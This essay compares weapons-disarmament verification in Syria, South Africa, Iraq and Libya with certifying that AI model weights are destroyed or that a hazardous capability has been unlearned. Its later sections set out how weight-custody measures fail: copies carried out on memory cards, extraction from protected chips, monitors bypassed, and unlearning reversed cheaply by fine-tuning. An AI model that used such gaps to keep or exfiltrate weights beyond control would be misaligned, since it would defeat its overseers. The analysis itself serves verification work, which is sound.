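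The last point is true. Rozei reports that OPCW investigators also found that Islamic State forces had used chemical weapons. If rebels had made some of the weapons, Assad's government could have honestly left those out of its declaration. But this is a very poor explanation for the bombs, which were designed for aircraft and resembled ones the investigators had linked to Syria's air force. It also doesn't explain the contradictions that inspectors found in Syria's paperwork from the start, or what its former experts said in interviews.

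Russia also objects to an October 2025 decision that lets Syria destroy some finds quickly on the spot in exceptional cases, calling it a dangerous precedent. A somewhat different difficulty is that destroying chemicals quickly could also destroy evidence of who made them and how many there were. But leaving unstable chemicals in place endangers people nearby, and somebody might steal them. The OPCW has been working with Syria on procedures that would preserve evidence, but it still has to balance these risks.

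### Deciding when to stop looking

The 2021 suspension was supposed to last until Syria had completed every measure the Executive Council demanded in 2020, including resolving all the open issues. In November 2025 the members changed this condition to let the council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". According to the May 2026 report, Syria had still not completed any of the measures. The council restored its rights anyway in July, and in September diplomats still counted 19 open issues.

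The decision to restore Syria's rights is easy to defend. Syria's leaders in 2026 had not hidden the weapons and were helping to find them, so punishing them would probably have made the search harder. But the decision was a judgement about Syria's cooperation, not a finding that its declaration was complete.

The OPCW will eventually have to decide whether to close the case. China told the Security Council in June that it should do so quickly, so that Syria could spend its resources on rebuilding, according to a UN press release. France replied, in effect, that the search had only begun to reveal what Assad had hidden. Katoub supports the search, but he told an interviewer that he didn't "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration." If he is right, inspectors may settle the known issues and visit every suspected site, and still have no evidence about an unrecorded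 store that nobody alive remembers.

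## Checking that South Africa, Iraq and Libya had given up their weapons programmes

A government that says it has ended its weapons programme makes a broader claim than one that hands over a list of weapons. Inspectors have to confirm that no bombs, materials or hidden factories remain, and that nobody is about to start again. They have attempted this in South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear bombs before telling anyone; in Iraq, which destroyed much of its arsenal in secret; and in Libya, which let foreigners take its programme away.

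Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in all three nuclear inspections for the IAEA. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), he estimates that inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field in Iraq from 1991 to 1995. Investigating the weapons side of the South African and Libyan programmes took about 30 person-days each. Despite the greater effort in Iraq, its result was the one that powerful governments refused to believe.

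### Rebuilding South Africa's history from its uranium

South Africa completed six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1989, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991. Ten days later, South Africa signed an agreement to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. It declared the uranium but not its former use in weapons, which the agreement didn't require it to disclose.

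The IAEA then had to check whether the declaration was complete. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less. Apart from losses, the uranium-235 that enters the plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product and the tails. If some seems to be missing, the owner may have hidden some of the product.

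Suppose a plant makes 500 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from 109 tonnes of natural uranium. The natural uranium contains 776 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 450 end up in the product and 326 in the waste, known as tails. The tails weigh nearly 109 tonnes and contain 0.300% uranium-235. If the plant recorded this as 0.275%, about 27 kilograms of uranium-235 would appear to be missing. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so this small measurement error could make it look as if someone had stolen enough uranium for one.

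According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), there was an apparent discrepancy in the material balance for the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. The plant's managers had measured the product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, because they considered this material nearly worthless.

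The inspectors therefore also worked out how much the plant could have produced. Operating logs going back to the 1970s and electricity data from 1980 showed when each part of the plant had been running, including a halt in production from August 1979 to July 1981. The plant couldn't have enriched uranium during the halt, and faking the halt would have meant altering the logs, the electricity data and the records of uranium going in and out so that they all still agreed.

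The 1992 team found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. It had also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. It reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. This was accurate, but the report didn't mention the two shafts South Africa had dug at Vastrap in the 1970s for nuclear testing.

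De Klerk revealed the bombs' existence to parliament on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents. South African History Online puts the number of documents at about 12,000 and says the government was later described as trying to stop a successor from rebuilding the bombs.

Enough records survived for the inspectors to trace the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons. They compared the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and concluded that all of it had been returned. Records of other parts and materials were less complete. Armscor had only brief handwritten lists of the components it had removed from the five deliverable bombs, and none for the first bomb, a demonstration device. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments.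 But the identification numbers on the surviving parts matched the log books kept when the bombs were built.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further work on old records had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. It gave no figure for the remaining discrepancy, but said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent, given the normal uncertainties. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched reactor fuel, was still unexplained. The team found no sign that any usable weapons parts were left.

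The IAEA judged that several kinds of evidence agreed, and South Africa's cooperation made that judgement easier to accept. The government let inspectors visit every place they asked to see and gave them a standing invitation to return, but it refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

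That conclusion covered only the nuclear programme. South Africa had also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* reports that there was no international verification of either.

### Iraq destroys its weapons without witnesses

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest.

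Iraq handed over some weapons and kept others. According to Iraqi officials, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the military industries, ordered the secret destruction of the remaining weapons in July 1991. The officials later said these weapons would have complicated matters and prolonged the inspections. Iraq also said it had destroyed most of the documents.

The inspections in Iraq lasted more than seven years. Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments, but they often couldn't tell how many bombs the fragments came from or what the bombs had contained. They made the problem worse by rushing to destroy equipment before anyone had studied it. Kelley recalls that when inspectors later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was.

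Iraq also lied about having a biological weapons programme. It admitted to one only on 1 July 1995, when UNSCOM already had overwhelming evidence, and even then it denied having made any weapons. After Kamel defected to Jordan that August, Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and then made new declarations that admitted much more. Kamel told inspectors that all the weapons had been destroyed. But he had helped to hide them, and the new documents showed how much Iraq had been concealing, so inspectors had reason to doubt any Iraqi account.

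The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. By then the IAEA had no unresolved questions about nuclear disarmament, though it still had to check what happened while inspectors were away. UNSCOM had made considerable progress but couldn't verify that Iraq had destroyed all its other banned weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

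### When missing proof looks like hidden weapons

UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began inspections in November 2002. In December, Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages. UNMOVIC (2003) found little new information in it about the banned programmes. In March 2003, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and listed what Iraq could do to settle each one.

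One question was what had happened to about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, for which Iraq had given several explanations. Another came from an air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Inspectors were trying to match the bombs Iraq had made or bought against those it had used, destroyed or kept, so if the document was right, another 6,526 might still exist. Iraq replied that the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991.

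This is the same kind of calculation as the uranium balance, and again the largest quantities were the hardest to measure, whether tonnes of waste or thousands of bombs dropped in a war. South Africa could use plant logs to reduce the discrepancy, but Iraq had far fewer reliable records.

UNMOVIC was careful about what it concluded from the weapons Iraq had not accounted for. It wrote that it "cannot discount the possibility" that some bombs of one type remained. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March that Iraq needed to provide credible accounts of the missing items, or the items themselves, "if they exist".

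George W. Bush was less careful in his State of the Union address that January. He took an estimate of 30,000 munitions that could deliver chemical agents, subtracted the 16 that inspectors had found, and said that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for the remaining 29,984 or given any evidence that he had destroyed them. A listener could easily conclude that Iraq had 29,984 chemical munitions.

A government's failure to prove that it destroyed its weapons is weaker evidence that it still has them if an innocent government would often fail too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government has kept its weapons. If it has, it certainly can't prove that it destroyed them. If it destroyed them and has good records, it might fail to prove it only 10% of the time, so a failure raises the chance of hidden weapons to 91%. But if it burned its records, it might fail 90% of the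 time, and a failure raises the chance to only 53%.

Iraq was much closer to the second case. Its years of lying were a separate reason for suspicion, and an observer could reasonably have started with a probability well above 50% that it still had weapons. It also made sense for UNMOVIC to put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had broken its obligations by destroying weapons unsupervised. But placing the burden there didn't make the weapons any more likely to exist.

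Some suspicions were easier to test. American officials thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. In early 2003, IAEA inspectors searched the files of Iraqi trading companies and copied their hard drives. They found that the tubes matched the casing of an Italian rocket, and that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. In March, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

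The Iraq Survey Group, the large American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more. It also judged that Saddam intended to resume chemical weapons work if sanctions ended, although the government had no formal written plan for reviving its banned programmes.

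Iraq still had some old chemical weapons. The survey group had found a small number of abandoned munitions, and the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 between 2004 and 2011. All of them dated from before the 1991 war. Many had corroded, but some still held enough agent to injure soldiers. Iraq's declarations were incomplete, as inspectors suspected, but the country had no active arsenal of the kind that governments had described. Saying that Iraq had no chemical weapons was therefore literally false, though close to the truth about what its army could use.

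### What left Libya, and what its government left out

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its banned weapons. A Pakistani smuggling network had sold it thousands of centrifuge parts for enriching uranium and had also supplied drawings of a nuclear bomb.

The United States removed the centrifuge equipment, the machine tools for making more, and a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Enriched reactor fuel went back to Russia. The IAEA had no secure place to keep the bomb drawings, so it sent them to the United States and Britain. Kelley, one of the two inspectors who examined the drawings, admits that nobody can know whether they were the only copies.

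Libya gave the two weapons inspectors access to about 20 sites, all within roughly 100 kilometres of Tripoli. The inspectors had no outside intelligence about where else to look. Kelley writes that once Britain and the United States agreed that Libya had made great progress, and sanctions ended, Libya quickly stopped cooperating.

Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, all in bulk containers, according to Arms Control Today's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. It also declared 1,390 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons, and in 2004 it destroyed 3,563 empty bombs. It began destroying the mustard agent in October 2010 and had destroyed about 13.5 tonnes by February 2011, when a heating unit failed. The uprising against Gaddafi began at about the same time.

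In November 2011 Libya's new government declared munitions filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi's government had left out of its declaration. Arms Control Today's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* reports that the new government declared more omitted stocks in February 2012. As in Syria later, outsiders got a fuller list only after the government that wrote the first one had fallen. The final totals reported to the UN Security Council (2018) were 26.3 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,770 unfilled weapons, about 1.6 tonnes and 207 items more than the earlier figures.

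Germany, Canada and the United States helped Libya resume the work, and Libya destroyed the last of the mustard by early 2014. In 2016 Denmark led an operation to ship the remaining ingredients to Germany, about 500 tonnes according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Successful completion of destruction, in Germany, of the remnants of Libya's chemical* (2018). The OPCW verified the destruction of the last of them on 23 November 2017, almost 14 years after Gaddafi's announcement.

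### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

In South Africa, the IAEA counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. It applied a similar rule to the Kalahari test shafts, which crews filled with sand and concrete in July 1993. The standard is sensible for objects, but it doesn't establish how hard starting again would be, which depends largely on the people who would do it.

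MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in a limited sense, though people often say this is impossible because the physics is published. They reasoned that designers also need tacit knowledge, which will disappear when they die if they stop work and train no successors. A later team would still have the textbooks, but it would have to reinvent much of the weapon by trial and error.

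As historical evidence, they recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Libya's case supports their argument. It had a full set of bomb drawings, but inspectors found no sign that it had anyone who could turn them into a weapon.

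South Africa's record is more mixed. Its bombs were gun-type devices, the simplest design, which fire one piece of uranium into another. A small team began work on the mechanical parts in 1972 and had a complete device, apart from the uranium, by mid-1977. The enrichment plant didn't produce enough uranium for it until the second half of 1979. So uranium was the bottleneck for a crude bomb, and forgetting how to design one would delay a new programme much less than losing the uranium. But South Africa didn't finish the first bomb that met its own standards for safe storage and delivery until August 1987. The engineering experience behind that bomb would probably be harder to replace than the knowledge of how to design a crude one.

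Unlike the first team, a later one would know that the weapon can work, and it could use better computers and machine tools in place of some of the lost skill. Experienced people might also move abroad and teach others.

Chemical weapons depend less on rare skills. Iraq built most of its main chemical weapons plant in about three years, and UNMOVIC judged Iraq's bombs unsophisticated and fairly easy to make. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had presumably lost its stock of aerial bombs but had largely kept the ability to replace it, since the people who could design them were still available in 2003.

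Even where know-how fades, nobody can measure how much is left. An inspector could interview every retired designer and still not learn whether they could build a bomb together. The loss of know-how is therefore a reason to expect that rebuilding a weapons programme will get slower over the decades, but it is a poor basis for certifying that the capability is gone as of a particular date.

### Watching for a restart

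Since inspectors can't remove what people know, they watch for the equipment, materials and staff that a new programme would need. The UN approved a long-term plan for this in Iraq in October 1991 and added a system for tracking imports and exports in 1996.

Iraq had to report every six months on the sites under monitoring, including their equipment, materials, products and staff. Inspectors then visited to compare the reports with what they saw. The IAEA's team carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998, mostly at ordinary factories. It kept a database of machine tools across the country and checked their serial numbers, so that it would notice if a tool disappeared or was put to a new use. It also sampled rivers for traces of secret plutonium production.

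Monitoring is useful only if inspectors return before a new programme can finish. Iraq had built its main biological weapons plant and produced over 27,000 litres of agent in two years, so visits every few months would have given plenty of warning. The four years without inspectors, from 1998 to 2002, were long enough to build such a plant twice. Iraq hadn't done so, but inspectors could establish this only by going back.

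Inspectors found that Iraq had tested a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, to 183 kilometres, violating the UN's limit of 150. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision in March 2003. Inspectors also found that Iraq had repaired some chemical equipment that UNSCOM had destroyed, and was using it to make chlorine and phenols. Both chemicals have civilian uses, but the repairs showed that UNSCOM had not put the equipment permanently out of use.

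Keeping track of people was harder. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its whole chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's database had more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at one site. UNMOVIC wanted their employment histories since 1998, because inspectors would have reason to visit a fertilizer company if a group of former weapons chemists had moved there.

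In Libya, inspectors found missile factories with furnaces that could have melted enough uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon dropped the factories from its regular inspections because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley considers this a mistake, since the furnaces were among the country's few pieces of equipment that would have been important for making a weapon.

The IAEA stopped monitoring South Africa's old weapons equipment in 2004. By then, its owners had sold or moved much of it to other industries. South Africa no longer has an enrichment plant, but it still holds between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*. A new government could use this uranium to skip the step that took longest in the 1970s, so the IAEA's regular inspection of it is the most important check on South Africa today.

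## Certifying that every copy of a model has been destroyed

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, fills about 500 gigabytes. That fits on one ordinary drive, or on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original.

Arms inspectors and nuclear accountants mostly deal with things that are hard to copy. Destroying an SS-20 missile left one fewer in the world, and taking uranium leaves less of it where it was stored. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who examines the original can't tell that it was copied.

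### Where the copies are

Suppose a developer wants to retire a model of this size. During training, the software regularly saved a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the weights, in case of a crash. The last few checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. Each machine that answers customers' questions holds a copy in memory. The backup system has probably copied the files, and cloud partners may run the model in their own data centres. Engineers also make compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely, and adapted versions for particular customers.

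If a developer has 2,000 copies of a model on servers, 200 checkpoints and six compressed versions, it has to erase 2,206 copies. Even with a 99.9% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance of erasing them all is 0.999²²⁰⁶, or about 11%. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they wouldn't really be, since one forgotten backup system could hold hundreds of copies. One surviving copy is also enough to replace all the others, whereas a hidden missile can't be used to make more missiles.

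Software can search a drive for a file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. But changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so the search would miss every other checkpoint and compressed version. It would also miss an encrypted copy, which looks like random noise.

Developers often train new models on text that an older model wrote, so other models may have learned from the retired one without containing any part of its file. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that one model's outputs often serve as another's inputs, so a regulator may have to order the destruction of several models in a chain. Customers may also have saved the model's answers and trained their own models on them, and the developer can't recall those. A certificate has to specify whether "every copy" includes such models.

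### What American regulators have ordered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models since 2019. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part".

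Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. In 2021, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to delete every model it had developed even partly from the users' biometric information. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to describe what it was keeping and why. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear to that as well.

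The FTC could demand records and further sworn reports on ten days' notice, and interview any staff who agreed. But the order didn't require anyone outside the company to watch the deletion or search for other copies. It imposed strong liability, which NIST's certificate for erased drives doesn't mention, but included no test of whether every copy was gone.

Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. This shows only that the company reported the deletion, though Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, cites it as a demonstration that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is still believable, because Paravision had little reason to lie. The company told Biometric Update that in September 2020, before the order, it had released a new model made without those users' data.

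The FTC used similar terms in 2022 for WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports a $1.5 million penalty and, again, a 90-day deadline and a sworn statement. A 2023 order let the camera maker Ring keep models if deleting them was "technically infeasible".

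Other companies also held material that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC required Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 60 days to identify everyone who had received the images and tell those recipients to delete them. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. Independent assessors also had to review the company's information security, but such a review doesn't check whether the third parties deleted the material.

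The FTC issued more such orders up to January 2025, but it may be moving away from them. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador saying that these deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos, which the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014 without telling users. Clarifai also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It didn't disclose how long it had used those models, and outsiders don't know whether other models derived from them survive.

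All of these statements cover only the copies that a particular company held or had shared, so they don't show that no copy exists. They are also probably more reliable than similar statements about a leading language model would be, because a company ordered to destroy such a model would have far more reason to keep a spare copy than Paravision had. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million. The New York Times has asked a court to order OpenAI to destroy all its models that incorporate the newspaper's articles.

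### Destroying the books but not the model

In a 2025 copyright settlement, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated files, but it didn't have to destroy any model. Three authors had sued the company, which had allegedly downloaded and stored more than seven million pirated books, according to NALSAR Tech Law Forum. In June, before the settlement, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was infringement.

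This fits the ruling, which faulted the pirated library and not the training. But NALSAR Tech Law Forum objects that a remedy aimed at stored files avoids the question of whether information a model has already absorbed can be erased. Models sometimes retain text word for word. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that it had destroyed a set of books while fragments of them remained in its model.

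### Serial numbers, keys and witnesses

A serial number identifies a drive, but someone can copy the weights off the drive without moving it. Chain of custody works for weights only if they have always stayed on listed machines that log every attempt to read them out. If the log starts a month after training, it won't show copies made during that month.

Cryptographic erase is more promising because it is the only mechanism that works on copies nobody has listed. If the developer has kept the weights encrypted since training began, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on forgotten backups and stolen drives.

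To run the model, though, a computer has to decrypt the weights. Some AI chips can do this in a protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips of various makes. Since enough effort can defeat this protection, the certificate should state how much effort it assumes an attacker would make.

The key is also much easier to copy than the model. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, short enough to write on a sticky note. The method is therefore sound only if a tamper-resistant device generates the key and never releases it in readable form. Inspectors can put serial numbers on a handful of such devices, watch a crew crush them, and count them as they did with missiles. If they watched an engineer delete the weights from a server, they would learn that one copy was gone but not how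 many remained.

### Proving that a device's memory is empty

Even for one server, the witness normally has to believe the machine's own report that it has erased the file. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik found a way around this in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They wanted to remove malicious code from small devices, such as sensors, without trusting the software already on them. Their method works like this:

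1. The verifier establishes how much writable memory the device has.
2. The verifier sends exactly that much random data, and the device stores it over everything else.
3. The device calculates a short checksum from all the data and returns it. The last part of the data serves as the key for this calculation, so the device can't start early and discard the data as it arrives.
4. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results.

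Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps 100 bytes of its old contents has to drop 100 bytes of the new data. Without those bytes it can't calculate the checksum, and it has practically no chance of guessing a 128-bit checksum correctly. The method is also practical for large machines, since sending 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes.

The proof works only if the verifier knows the true size of the memory. If the verifier overlooks 124 gigabytes of spare capacity on a solid-state drive, the drive can keep that much old data, and five such drives would have room for the whole 500-gigabyte model. The verifier also has to cut the device off from other computers, because one of them could store the random data and calculate the checksum for it.

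If both conditions hold, the proof is much better evidence than a certificate that repeats the drive's own report. But it covers only one device, so it would still succeed if the owner had copied the weights to another machine beforehand.

### Looking for copies that nobody declared

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspectors caught cheating under nuclear treaties. The strongest verification systems had no known major failures. The IAEA's earlier inspections repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, and inspectors now rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them.

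Baker thinks states could verify AI treaties too, if they prepare well, but that conclusion is about training on thousands of specialized chips. Such training needs a large building and a lot of electricity, which makes it at least somewhat like a missile factory. A finished model needs much less. Seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold all 500 gigabytes of the model, and many AI servers contain eight. A copy that nobody is running needs only storage, which could be small enough to fit in a drawer.

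Inspectors also cannot detect a hidden copy from a distance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, such as those from a neutron detector that distinguished SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. They argue that nobody has an equivalent for predicting harmful behaviour by AI systems. Nobody has one for finding weights either, because a drive with a model on it emits nothing that distinguishes it from a drive with other files on it.

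Inspectors could still monitor what leaves a site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. The large size of the weights would help. Suppose the machines that hold a 500-gigabyte model normally send out 10 gigabytes of text a day. Copying the model over the network would take 50 days' worth of traffic, which a monitor should notice. If the network physically limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the copying would take almost six days. But the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card, so guards would also have to control who can touch the machines.

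Records can help check a developer's declaration after the fact. Storage bills, access logs, network traffic and the cloud partner's own accounts should all agree with its list of copies. Like South Africa's enrichment records, these records would be hard to falsify consistently if the developer were hiding a cluster of servers.

Whistleblowers are the other main source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) counts whistleblower programmes among six largely independent approaches that states could combine, most of which rely on devices built into or attached to chips. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret. If ten employees know about a hidden copy and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But one person can hide a model, whereas Syria's chemical weapons programme needed more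 than one person to run. If an engineer took a copy home and told nobody, no one else could report it.

### A model kept in custody from its first day

A developer that plans for destruction before training starts could combine these mechanisms. Two tamper-resistant devices would each generate a random number, and the two numbers would be combined to form the encryption key, so neither number alone would reveal anything about it. The developer would keep one device and the regulator the other. The developer would encrypt every checkpoint, backup and compressed version of the model from the first write, and only listed chips could decrypt them. Monitors would log everything that left the network.

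To retire the model, the regulator would destroy its own device while its staff watched. It wouldn't have to trust the developer's report or find all 2,206 copies. Proofs of erasure could then clear the memory of the listed servers, where decrypted weights might remain.

The certificate could state that no usable copy remains, assuming that nobody broke the cipher, extracted the key or the weights from a protected chip, or bypassed the monitors. That is a strong claim by the standards of the other fields. The certificate wouldn't cover models trained on the retired model's answers, and the developer would still have the training data, code and staff to train a similar model.

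Baker recommends that states build a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend quickly if the political will appears. The case for starting early is even stronger for weights, because an early gap in verification can't be filled later.

### A model that is already out

Once someone has released or stolen readable weights, no one can reliably certify that every copy is gone. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't know who had already downloaded them. Australia's health department had the same problem after it withdrew billing records it had published.

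A regulator can still collect sworn statements from known holders and order hosting sites to take the files down. These measures make the model harder to find. The sworn statements may be true, but they should name the holders they cover and not claim that "every copy" has been destroyed.

A developer whose model has been stolen may have a reason to keep its own last copy. Investigators who seize a suspicious file need something to compare it with, and a stored hash matches only an exact duplicate. That copy could stay encrypted under a key that the regulator and the developer hold jointly, as American scientists proposed for warhead templates.

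## Certifying that a capability has been removed from a model still in use

A developer usually wants to keep selling its model and remove only the knowledge that people could use to do serious harm. It might want the model to explain vaccines to a student, but not to help anyone make a virus more contagious. The certificate therefore has to cover model weights that remain in use and that customers may be able to download and train further.

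Training the model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in the weights. A developer who wants it gone can either use unlearning to remove it after training or leave the relevant documents out of the training data.

### Whether unlearned facts come back

If a model fails to answer a question after unlearning, it may have lost the fact or merely stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished the two by retraining a model on 628 of 785 facts it had unlearned, then testing it on the other 157. They chose nearly independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning some wouldn't help with the rest. If the score on the 157 rose, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

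The scores rose almost to their old level. With all three unlearning methods, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. (Complete removal wouldn't have brought this figure to zero, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time.)

Two of the methods did much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model, with recovery below 35%. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make a method look better than it is.

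Newer methods have the same weakness. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting some facts and keeping others, but its method performs worse when someone retrains the model on the forgotten text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than competing methods, but not as well as retraining from scratch without the data.

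Removed knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that doesn't include it. A customer that fine-tunes a certified model on its own documents could undo the removal without knowing it.

### Leaving the documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing about 8% of the training documents because they contained terms linked to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

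This is a big improvement, but the cost to an adversary is still small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the adversary already has suitable text. The text may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the datasets and test questions they used. Once someone publishes such a collection, however, other adversaries can use it for free.

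Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left out viral proteins, then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance. It was less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. That was at least 350 times the cost for a model with 35 million weights, partly because each training step costs more in a bigger model.

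Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed one-thirtieth as much training as the filtered model to match it at predicting medical text when they removed whole documents, and one seven-thousandth as much when they removed individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred.

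Another approach is to store the sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. The approach helped most when the training data was incompletely labelled. With only half the data labelled, a filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, while a model with removable parts did as well as an ordinary model after 60%.

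Most of these experiments used models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Rathi and Radford, and separately Roland and colleagues, found that filtering worked better as models grew. This is encouraging, but a model with a trillion weights is more than 100 times larger than any model in that range.

### The cost of relearning as a unit

Surveyors can release a former nuclear site because a regulator has set a dose limit in millirem. Hazardous knowledge has no comparable unit, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet converts their models' scores into biological risk.

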